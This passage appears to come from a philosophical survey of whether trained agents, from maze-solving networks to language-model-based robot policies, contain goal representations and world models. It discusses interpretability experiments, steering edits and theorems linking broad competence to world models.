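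The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they removed the cheese, chose a target square, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to it, which doesn't fall just because a path is long. Over all the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the result was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

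These numbers are modest. If each correct move had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow a ten-step path without error only about 1.3% of the time, though it could still reach the target by a longer route. Some squares were much easier targets than others, especially those near the agent's usual route to the top right. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

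Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. The activations do meet Ward's condition to some extent, since marking a square can draw the agent there through different sequences of moves. But marking a square seems to work by making the network respond as though there were cheese on it. The agent sometimes ignores a marked square, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. The researchers also recorded how the activations change when cheese is present. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often acted as if the cheese weren't there, but adding the difference did not make it more likely to go for the cheese. These results fit a state with the descriptive content "cheese here" at least as well as one with the directive content "go here".

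A single state may both represent where the cheese is and direct the agent towards it, especially in a network trained only to approach cheese. To separate the two roles, researchers could train an agent to approach cheese when the walls are blue and avoid it when they are red. If the same channels tracked the cheese in both cases, they would be descriptive, and other parts of the network would determine whether the agent approached or avoided it.

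Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, question whether we should expect agents to represent facts separately from goals. Standard reinforcement learning defines the possible states of the world first and then attaches rewards to them. They propose instead that an agent's goals determine which states it distinguishes. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes there as equivalent, but if she also wants coffee, she needs to distinguish the routes that pass a café. This is a plausible explanation of why the maze network tracks cheese so carefully, but it doesn't rule out agents that represent facts separately from their goals. Adams's rats had learned that the lever produced sugar, and they could use that knowledge differently once they no longer wanted sugar.

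### When goals pull in different directions

The maze network has two tendencies, towards the cheese and towards the corner, and neither is much use if the agent keeps switching between them. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), Shea argues that accounts of agency have neglected this problem. Some philosophers and engineers attribute goals to a system purely because doing so makes sense of its behaviour, an approach Shea calls outcome-directedness. This approach ensures coherence, since behaviour that keeps undermining itself doesn't fit any sensible set of goals. Shea contrasts it with accounts that require real internal representations of goals, which don't guarantee coherence. A system could represent each of its goals accurately, work out the best way to achieve each one, and still undo with one action what it had just achieved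 with another.

Shea gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants food but also wants her friends' respect. She has to weigh these against each other fairly consistently, or she will get neither. He concludes that a realist about representation should add mechanisms for coherence to the account of what makes a system an agent. Coherence is a matter of degree, and human beings are often incoherent too. The need for it grows as a system gets better at pursuing each of its goals.

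The maze network has at least a crude form of coherence. Because nearby cheese attracts it more strongly, each step towards the cheese tends to make the next one more likely. If distant cheese had attracted it more, it might have turned back every time it got close. But this coherence is a side effect of how the attraction works and needn't involve a mechanism that compares the cheese with the corner. When Mini and colleagues strengthened the pull of the corner and weakened the pull of the cheese at the same time, each edit had its usual effect, as we would expect if the two tendencies were largely separate.

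The corridor agent can't be incoherent in this way because it has only one thing to find. Shea's requirement therefore does little to settle whether the agent's state B represents anything, and he doesn't intend it as a condition on representation. It helps determine how much of an agent a system is. Butlin ties agency to learning from the consequences of actions, so the corridor agent would count as an agent on his account, though on Shea's it would be a very simple one.

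### The syntax and semantics of goals

Abel and Ho clarify what a goal representation would be by borrowing the distinction in linguistics between syntax, which is how expressions combine, and semantics, which is what they mean. In reinforcement learning, they suggest, rewards are the basic expressions, and the rules for adding up and discounting rewards combine them into values. Rewards and values both refer to a preference ordering over policies, or ways of behaving.

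A reward of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself. In the corridor, always turning the correct way earns 4 a trial, always turning left earns 1.95 on average, and always turning the wrong way earns −0.1. If engineers multiply every reward by 10 and add 5, the averages become 45, 24.5 and 4. The ranking stays the same, so on this account the two sets of rewards express the same goal. Other changes can alter which behaviour earns the most. If the agent gets an extra point for each step forward, it can earn points for ever by stepping back and forth. Also taking away a point for each step back removes this incentive, because the points cancel out.

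Some preferences can't be expressed in this language at all. Abel and Ho describe a 2021 proof that, in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward can capture if it depends only on the current situation. A small example, not theirs, shows why. Suppose the agent passes through two junctions and we want it to turn the same way at both, whichever way that is. Each policy's value is the reward for its first turn plus the reward for its second, so

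value(left, left) + value(right, right) = value(left, right) + value(right, left)

The two acceptable policies together have the same four rewards as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both be worth more. A reward that also depended on the agent's earlier turn could easily express the preference.

This account makes clear what engineers say when they write down a reward, but not whether a trained agent has any goal representation of its own. The corridor agent follows one policy and needn't rank any others. The account also can't distinguish two agents with the same preferences if one has a state that stands for the food's location and the other has a long list of responses.

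Abel and Ho think that goals should combine in systematic ways, which suggests a further test. They imagine a rat that can fetch a big cheese and a small blue one, and can also fetch the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send it straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. A rat that combined the goals would find a route to all three. Researchers could try the same thing with an edited network by marking two squares and seeing whether the agent visits both. The maze network is a poor candidate because its games always ended when it reached the cheese. An agent that had learned to collect several things, one or two at a time, would be a better candidate, particularly if it could plan an efficient route through a combination it had never met in training.

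## Does broad competence prove that an agent has a model of its world?

As the taxi-route networks showed, success at one task doesn't prove that an agent has a model of its surroundings. Several theorists have tried to prove that an agent must have such a model if it succeeds at enough different tasks. If they are right, we could learn something about what a capable agent contains without looking inside it.

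The answer depends heavily on what "model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to everything from learned simulators to video generators, and that we can view even a policy as implicitly containing one.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claims that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby concluded that designing a regulator without first building a model was pointless.

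Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than the claim that every competent agent has a model of its world. They counted a regulator as successful if it made the outcome vary as little as possible. Suppose a device can cool a room or warm it with either of two equally good heaters. A device that picks a heater at random does as well as one that always uses the first. The theorem shows only that the simplest successful devices always do the same thing in the same situation. Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model because it matches states of the room to actions, heating when the room is cold and cooling when it is warm.

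Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that this leaves out good regulators that are more complex than they need to be. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, raise the more serious problem that the rule may assign the same action to every state. If a room always loses heat at the same rate, a heater that stays on low all day may regulate it perfectly, but its rule, "stay on", carries no information about the room.

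### How an agent's choices reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues consider a more demanding kind of competence. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. In each state it can choose between at least two actions. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and the action, and they don't change over time. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an estimate of all these transition probabilities, so a record of the current state wouldn't count.

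The agent receives a goal as an input. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these into sequences, and a goal can include alternative sequences. For example, Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that may either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

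The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

An invented example shows how such an agent's choices reveal a probability. Suppose an agent can push a sticking door, which opens with probability P on each push. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can step left and then have the door open at most 6 times in ten pushes, or step right and then have it open more than 6 times in ten. Each push has the same chance of working whatever the agent did before, so its first step is in effect a bet on whether the door will open more than 6 times.

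If P is 0.7, "more than 6" has a 65% chance and "at most 6" has a 35% chance, so a perfect agent steps right. If we change the 6 in the goal to 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, and the agent steps left. Its choice changes at 7, so we estimate P as 7/10, or 0.7. We can get this estimate from the agent's first steps, without looking inside it or watching it push the door. Doing the same for every state, action and outcome recovers all the transition probabilities.

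An imperfect agent gives a rougher answer. With a δ of 0.5, it may choose the worse bet as long as that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. Its choice could then first change at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. More pushes narrow the range. Each push adds two sub-goals and the first step adds one, so a goal with 50 pushes has depth 101. Richens and colleagues prove that

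|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, where the bound is loosest, it works out as follows.

| Depth of goals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it reaches that level on all goals up to depth 1,001, its choices still determine the probability P to within 0.07. For a rare event with a P of 0.01, however, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.014 even for a perfect agent. That is larger than P itself, so the agent could be competent in this sense while acting as if the event never happened.

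The theorem doesn't apply to most of the agents that researchers have looked inside. The corridor agent can't see where the food is and doesn't take goals as an input. The blind agents that navigated houses were given a goal, but it was always a single place to reach. Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a model. But it doesn't show that his robots had models, because they never had to carry out long chains of goals on request.

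### Agents whose success proves little

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step doesn't need a model of this kind. Suppose pushing and pulling the door have exactly the same effect. An agent that wants it open at the next step can do either, and its choice is the best possible whether the door opens 10% or 90% of the time, so we can't learn from the choice how often the door opens. Even when one action works better, the agent only needs to know which one, not how often it works. Such an agent might still have a model, but we couldn't infer this from its success.

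Most trained agents are neither this short-sighted nor able to pursue any goal on request. They learn to maximise a single reward over time. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much such an agent's policy reveals to someone who starts out knowing nothing about its world. For a very broad class of rewards, learning which policy is optimal provides exactly this much information:

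number of states × log₂(number of actions) bits

In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits of information. Describing how that world works takes 1,900 numbers, because each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 19 independent probabilities. The policy therefore provides about a fortieth of a bit for each number. So an agent can be perfect at the one task it was trained to do while its policy reveals very little about how its world works.

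Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. The researchers then gave them a simplified set of either-or goals. At a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. At every depth the agents failed completely on some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition, but the method still worked when they did well on average.

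This result shows that researchers can extract a model from an agent's choices in a small world, but not that competence leads an agent to form one. The researchers built these agents to estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them, so the method recovered estimates they already knew were there. Testing a model-free agent that had learned to pursue many goals would be more informative.

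### Randomised agents and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never acts at random. Without that assumption, an agent that knew nothing about the door could flip a coin between the two bets and achieve at least half the best possible chance of success. Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that a similar bound still holds for randomised agents if δ is below 0.5.

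Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows randomised agents, and only requires them to do well on average across the either-or goals. The proof depends on how much a wrong bet costs. If two bets have chances of 80% and 20%, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, then

δ = w × (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75w

So if δ is 0.15 for this goal, the agent picks the wrong bet 20% of the time. If the chances are 51% and 49%, even an agent that always picks the wrong bet has a δ of only about 0.04. To do well on average, the agent must therefore get most of the lopsided bets right, and those bets are enough to estimate P.

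Another assumption is that the agent sees the state it is in, but Cifuentes proves that the result holds without it, even if every state looks the same and the agent can never tell where it is. The agent needs knowledge only to choose its first step, which places its bet. Because the either-or goals have no time limit, it can then wander at random and will eventually push the door often enough. Cifuentes accepts that an agent can therefore achieve a goal without realising it. The result might fail if the agent had to be quick, or if its goals concerned what it observes instead of the hidden states.

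This makes the theorem weaker evidence that capable agents understand their surroundings. In these cases, the agent must have the right probability and do some arithmetic with it, but it doesn't need to navigate. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, prove a result about observations instead. If the environment can be reset so that the same histories recur, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts what it will observe.

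For hidden states, Nayebi asks what the agent's memory must contain. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so we can't generally recover the hidden transition probabilities from behaviour. But if two histories make different observations likely, an agent that bets well on what it will observe must have different memories after them. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

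The result that best fits the corridor agent comes from Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. They consider an agent that may be in either of two worlds, isn't told which, and reaches a state that looks the same in both but calls for different actions. Blue-lamp and yellow-lamp trials are like this. If the agent always reaches the junction, and we ignore the lower value of later rewards, their theorem says that

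difference between memories ≥ 1 − 2 × (reward lost / cost of a wrong turn)

The difference between the agent's memory states after one lamp and after the other is 0 if they are distributed in the same way, and 1 if the two lamps never lead to the same memory state. With Bakker's rewards, a wrong turn reduces the agent's reward by 4.1. An agent that turns the wrong way on 10% of trials loses 0.41 per trial on average, so the difference must be at least 0.8.

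This confirms, allowing for some mistakes, that a successful corridor agent must remember something that depends on the lamp. It doesn't show that the agent has a world model. To recover transition probabilities from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory contains enough information to predict how well the agent could do at many other goals, which test what each action leads to.

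### Encoded in the policy or used by the agent?

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but they acknowledge that this does not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. They also make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

Suppose a mathematician works out the best first step for every either-or goal and puts the answers in a table, together with directions for getting from each state to every other. A robot then looks up what to do. We could recover the correct probabilities from the robot's choices, although it never calculates with them. For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, and goals with 50 attempts, the table of first steps would have about 100,000 entries, which would easily fit on a phone. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the theorem shows that the policy carries information about the world, but it doesn't show that the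 system reaches Level 3, where it uses an internal state that carries that information.

A lookup table is less realistic if the agent can pursue every goal up to a certain depth. Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so as depth increases, any network soon becomes too small to store a separate answer for each one. An agent that succeeds at goals it never met in training must work out its answers from something more compact, and an estimate of each transition probability would be enough. This is a good reason to expect that the agent uses a model, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does. To confirm it, researchers would have to find the model in the network, as Taufeeque and colleagues did when they found kernels that encode what happens when a box is pushed.

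MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Engineers built it to use a model, but they didn't require the model to describe the game. MuZero converts the current position into a list of numbers. From this list and a possible move, the model calculates another list, which stands in for the next position. MuZero uses the model to search through possible continuations before each move. From each list, it predicts reward, value and policy (which moves are promising). MuZero is trained only to make these three predictions accurate, so the lists don't have to record where the pieces are.

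In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was poor at predicting how well unfamiliar ways of playing would turn out. This limits how much MuZero can improve its play by planning. The program still does well partly because its learned policy directs the search towards moves for which the model is more accurate. We would expect the model to have this weakness from Nayebi's point about untested distinctions, since MuZero learns each game with one reward. So an agent can rely on a model to choose its actions even if nobody could recover the rules of the game from that model.

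### Are intervention tests circular?

Richens and colleagues warn in a footnote that using interventions to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. They rely on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which says that an agent that keeps doing well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. An agent that responds appropriately whenever researchers edit its record of the world is doing well under changes of this sort. So Richens and colleagues argue that requiring such responses comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal model.

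The reasoning isn't circular, because its premise is an experimental result that could have been different. Researchers make the edit to find out whether the agent responds appropriately, and agents often don't. Editing the encoded position redirected one taxi-route network but mostly failed in another. If only agents with a causal model can pass the test, that makes it a better test. Richens and colleagues' own argument has a similar form, since they describe learning a competent policy as informationally equivalent to learning a world model.

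They have a stronger point about probes. Researchers choose the labels used to train a probe, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or partly in each. Overly flexible maps cause the same problem for causal abstraction. The either-or method avoids this problem by relying only on the agent's choices, but it can miss what an agent has learned, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. An agent might learn a lot about its world and then plan badly, much as Leela sometimes found a checkmate and didn't play it.

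### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers far more systems, including thermostats and living things. They show that whenever an agent succeeds in keeping things as they should be, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that change sensibly as the agent acts and receives new observations.

Some pairs of agent state and environment state are acceptable, given what the observer takes the agent's goal to be. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable pairs that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer chooses such a set and says that the agent, in a given state, believes that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set.

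For the corridor agent, one such set pairs B with food on the left and the state after a yellow lamp with food on the right. The agent will reach the food in either case, so the observer can say that an agent in B believes the food is on the left. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed in this way are always consistent, meaning that after each action and observation, the new belief allows for every state of the environment that the old belief left possible.

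The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it, roughly that it is in a situation where the door stays open. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They think many systems fall in between, and mention work like Beer's on agents that seem to manage without a model. They can therefore accept these apparent counterexamples by saying that some models are more trivial than others. But then we can infer little about any particular regulator from the claim that "every good regulator has a model".

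Virgo and colleagues also hold that the model belongs partly to the observer, who has to decide what to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it. For the corridor agent, B is a belief about food if the observer thinks the agent's goal is to reach food, but it can be a belief about the lamp if the observer thinks the goal is to turn in the direction that matches the lamp.

The theorem therefore doesn't settle what B is about, but the observer's choice of goal needn't be arbitrary. Turning left in B became established because it led to food, so the observer has a reason to choose food as the goal. Virgo and colleagues similarly suggest that the goal a biologist attributes to an organism could stand in for a hypothesis about its evolutionary history.

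### Is there a fact of the matter?

Virgo and colleagues build on attempts to formalise Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do by asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do in its place. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if we can predict it reliably in this way. This can sound as if anything has beliefs whenever someone finds it convenient to say so.

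Dennett rejected that conclusion in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". He argued that data contain a real pattern if we can describe them more efficiently than by listing them item by item. Virgo and colleagues similarly say that the patterns in a system's behaviour that make an interpretation possible are real, even though an observer can choose whether to adopt that interpretation.

By this standard, we have little reason to attribute beliefs to a doorstop, since "it stays where it is" predicts everything it does. The corridor agent is nearly as simple. "It turns left in B" is at least as short as "in B it believes the food is on the left, and it wants food". The agent with the sticking door is a better candidate. With 50 pushes there are 51 either-or goals, one for each number from 0 to 50, and we can predict its choice in all of them if we know that it expects the door to open 70% of the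 time. The same figure should predict its choices for other goals involving the door.

Suppose a door opens 40% of the time, but the agent bets as if it opened 70% of the time. Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover an agent's model, including its mistakes, if we assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. This would be a fairly clear case of misrepresentation, because the agent's choices depend on a probability that it has wrong. But this version of the theorem can't prove that the agent has a model, because it assumes that the agent has one.

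There seems to be a fact about how much we gain by attributing beliefs to a system, even though the gain is a matter of degree and there is no sharp line between doorstops and detectives. But this fact is about behaviour. The robot with the table would make the same choices as an agent that calculated with an estimate of P, so we could predict both equally well by saying they expect the door to open 70% of the time. Only the second agent has an internal state that stands for the probability and guides its choices. We could tell them apart by intervening. Changing the second agent's estimate would shift all its bets about the door at once, whereas in the robot we would have to change the table entries one by one.

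## What do robot policies built on language models add?

Many recent robot policies are built from networks first trained on pictures and text. Researchers can probe and edit them much as they do maze agents and game programs, and can watch the effect on a real robot arm. But these policies are not a clear case of skill without language, because some of their internal structure may come from what people wrote.

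### From captions to movements

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the can of soup in the basket", and outputs a robot's movements. Its largest part is usually a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text to answer questions about pictures. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes two well-known designs. OpenVLA combines the language model Llama 2 with two image networks. π0 joins the vision-language model PaliGemma to a separate network, the action expert, which generates the movements. Both learn from demonstrations of robots doing tasks.

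A VLA's skill at moving therefore comes from action data. But it learns by imitation, like the network that copied the corridor agent's moves, so its states may be only about which movement matches the demonstration.

If we built the corridor agent on a language model and replaced the lamp with a written sentence, we couldn't tell from its success whether its state at the junction came from training in the corridor or from the text.

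### Finding "slow" inside a robot's network

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for traces of language in these models. Part of each layer adds together a fixed set of vectors, in amounts that depend on the input. They translated each vector into words by checking which tokens it would make most likely if it went straight to the network's output. One vector in PaliGemma favoured "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". They sampled ten vectors from every layer of PaliGemma and of π0, a robot policy built on PaliGemma, and found recognisable themes about equally often in both, which suggests that robot training left much of the word-like organisation in place.

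They then picked out vectors whose words concerned speed and turned them up. In simulation, turning up the "fast" vectors made OpenVLA's arm move 27.73% further on average than turning up the "slow" ones. For tests with a physical arm, they trained a version of π0 on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without mentioning the variation in the instructions. Turning up the "low" vectors produced the lowest lifts of a toy penguin. In another task, turning up the "slow" vectors produced the smallest movements per step, but the arm didn't carry these out. It made only the unedited network's movements, which the researchers compared with those the edited network would have made. In the π0 tests, the "high" and "fast" vectors had little effect, as did randomly chosen ones.

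These results are good evidence that robot policies inherit some representations from text. The researchers chose vectors by the words associated with them, and some of these vectors changed the robot's movement in the way the words describe. The network may have learned to connect "slow" with slow movement from earlier robot demonstrations, but the vector's link with the word came from language.

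### Choosing a banana over a fork

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of four VLAs to read the robot arm's position and its upcoming movements. For position, the probes scored between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They were less accurate for movements. Some of the VLAs receive the arm's position as an input, so it isn't surprising that a probe can read it. OpenVLA received only an image and an instruction, so its result is more informative.

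The researchers also used probes to steer π0.5, a later version of π0. When a probe's reading fell outside the range they wanted, they made the smallest change that would bring it back:

change in activations = (target reading − current reading) × w / |w|²

Here w is the list of the probe's weights, and |w|² is the sum of their squares. Suppose two activations have weights of 3 and 4, the reading is 2 and the target is 7. The method adds 0.6 to the first activation and 0.8 to the second, which raises the reading by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This guarantees the new reading, but the robot may not behave differently, so they tested its behaviour separately.

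| Preferred behaviour | No change | Changed instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Editing with a probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Editing the activations worked better than rewording the instruction in all four tasks. The edited states guide the arm, and their content seems at least partly directive, since the rest of the network still had to carry out the grasp. But each task offered only two options, and the researchers fitted the probes to recordings of the same policy doing the same task. A state that steers the arm towards the banana might represent the banana or just the place where it usually lies. Swapping the two objects after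 fitting the probe would help show which.

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes can also read from OpenVLA's activations how the situation changes from one moment to the next, better than baselines can. The paper concludes that OpenVLA contains a world model. Without an intervention, though, the result shows only that the activations contain this information, not that OpenVLA uses it.

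### Does the arm go to the object or to a place?

VLAs often fail when someone moves an object slightly. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites a benchmark on which such changes reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero, while π0.5 reached 38% at best. This suggests that the policies have learned to move towards particular places rather than towards objects.

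Grant and colleagues recorded the activations in π0.5's action expert during one task, then copied them into the network at every step of a trial with a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated trials, the arm's movements matched the recorded task better than the task in the new instruction. Random activations of the same size had no such effect. The figure was 52.1% for a smaller VLA called SmolVLA, and for some other VLAs it depended heavily on how the researchers measured a match.

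Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical arm, after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been in the recorded task. In all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position, where it closed on nothing or picked up whatever was there. They conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the researchers overwrote only the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. By that stage the network has almost finished computing the movement, so copying the activations comes close to copying the movement, and little computation remains that could adjust it to the new scene. When the researchers left the activations alone, the arm went to the moved object, so an earlier part of the network must use camera information about the object's location. The benchmark failures are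 better evidence that the network makes limited use of this information.

Another experiment in the same study is more informative about goals. The researchers replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, in a scene where ten different tasks were possible. They then added a single direction to the activations in an early layer of PaliGemma, at the positions where the instruction had been.

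| What π0.5 received | Chosen task completed |
| --- | --- |
| The real instruction | 139 of 150 trials |
| Filler | 12 of 150 |
| Filler, plus the direction for the chosen task | 113 of 150 |
| Filler, plus a random direction | 6 of 150 |
| Filler, plus another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

Here most of the network still had to compute the movement after the edit, so the edited state selects a task without specifying a path. Similar edits restored the task in three other VLAs, but not in a later version of OpenVLA. The researchers had calculated each direction from successful runs in the same scene, so we don't know whether it would select the same goal in a new one. They also gave the network its goal as a sentence, so this state can't show that a robot would form goal representations without language.

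### Instructions that the network registers but doesn't follow

A VLA may hardly need its instruction if the scene makes the task obvious. Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction. Its success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks that share a scene, and from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene gives more of a clue. On the second set of tasks, the later version of OpenVLA still succeeded 96% of the time with an empty instruction. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

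Yet a linear probe could tell different kinds of instruction apart, such as normal, negated and empty ones, with over 99% accuracy. The network encodes these differences, but they often don't change what the arm does. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the information reaches Level 1 but needn't reach Level 3.

Grant and colleagues also take the 99% figure to show that the network's grounding is intact and that failures with moved objects arise later, in the action pathway. The probe can't establish this, because its labels were kinds of instruction, not objects or their positions, and the network's input includes the instruction's wording. To find where the fault lies, researchers would have to probe for the moved object's position at successive stages, then correct the encoded position at each stage to see whether the arm recovers.

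Testing a policy with an empty instruction can't show whether it uses some words and ignores others. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, therefore altered instructions in five ways, using 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left", named objects that weren't in the scene, or removed the instruction. They then estimated how much each layer of the action expert in π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 contributed to the change in the predicted movement.

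Reversing the directions in an instruction had some of the largest effects, so the instructions do influence the movements. Naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T, it mattered about as much as replacing the object's name with a synonym. A policy that ignores the noun would also be unaffected by synonyms, so being unaffected by them doesn't show that a policy understands the words.

Wulff and Cangelosi say they tested whether language changes the movement, not whether the policy interprets it correctly. They scored every prediction against the original demonstration. If the instruction is changed from "left" to "right" and the policy correctly goes right, its score gets worse, just as it would if the change had only disrupted its movement. The results for π0.5 are less reliable because most of them rely on a quick estimate of what patching would do. The estimate's correlation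 with the results of actual patching was 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5.

### What does language pretraining contribute?

Training the same robot policy with and without language pretraining would show what language adds. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came close to this test. It turned several pretrained vision-language models into robot policies by adding less than 1% new parameters, and compared them with policies of the same kind trained from scratch. Without pretraining, performance fell sharply on two simulated benchmarks. But the policies trained from scratch lacked pretraining on images as well as on text, so the drop doesn't show how much language contributed.

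Zhang and colleagues also froze parts of the pretrained networks during robot training. In one benchmark, a robot attempts five tasks in a row, and a policy based on PaliGemma completed 3.51 on average. Freezing its image network reduced the average to 0.50, but freezing the vectors that encode words reduced it only to 3.49. The word vectors therefore needed no further adjustment, though the policy may still have depended on what they had already learned from text. The image network did need to change, and a further experiment with real photographs suggests that image representations learned alongside captions leave out details that a robot needs to control its movements.

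Other comparisons also don't isolate what language adds. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* that the original vision-language pretraining was a key source of a robot's performance, while extra training on questions about physical scenes gave uneven gains. *LA4VLA* (2026) reports that policies did better after training on instructions and movements without images, but the gain may have come from the movements rather than the words. In *VLA-0* (2025), an unmodified vision-language model that writes its movements as numbers outperformed a policy trained from scratch, but the two had different designs.

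A cleaner experiment would pretrain copies of one network on captioned images, on the same images with their captions shuffled, or on the images alone, and leave another copy with random weights. Every copy would then learn the same task from the same demonstrations, with a picture of the desired result instead of an instruction. Comparing success rates would show how much language helps. To learn whether language affects what the network represents, researchers would have to look in each copy for a state that tracks, say, a block's position, and check whether editing it redirects the arm. If editing such a state redirected the arm in the copy pretrained only on images, the state couldn't owe its content to text. The copies compared should do the task about equally well, since a more skilful policy might track the block better for reasons unrelated to language.

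Existing policies that take no language instructions aren't ready-made controls. Grant and colleagues included one, called ACT, but copying activations at their chosen point had no effect on it, so they learned nothing from it about transfer between tasks. ACT's image network was also first trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures that people had sorted into named categories.

Starting from a video model, as in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* notes that a policy built this way can still take language as input. Many video models also learn from captioned clips. A video-trained policy would isolate the contribution of language only if neither its videos nor its robot training included text.

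## How close are these states to beliefs and to the meaning of words?

Even if the position signals in the taxi-route network and the plans in the Sokoban agent are representations, they may be very unlike beliefs. Philosophers have long argued about whether animals have beliefs. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, held that the dispute was about whether the concept of belief properly applies to animals, not about what animals are like. To avoid a similar stalemate over trained agents, we can test separately for each feature that beliefs and words have.

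| Feature | Test | Evidence in wordless trained networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptual constancy | Does a state stay the same when one object gives the sensors different inputs? | Untested |
| Use in absence | Does the state guide action when its object is out of reach of the sensors? | Shown |
| Recombination | Can the agent handle new combinations of things it already represents? | Partly shown |
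| Availability to many tasks | Does one state serve several different goals? | Partly shown |
| Public norms | Do others correct the agent's use of a sign, and does it adjust? | Untested |

### One object, many appearances

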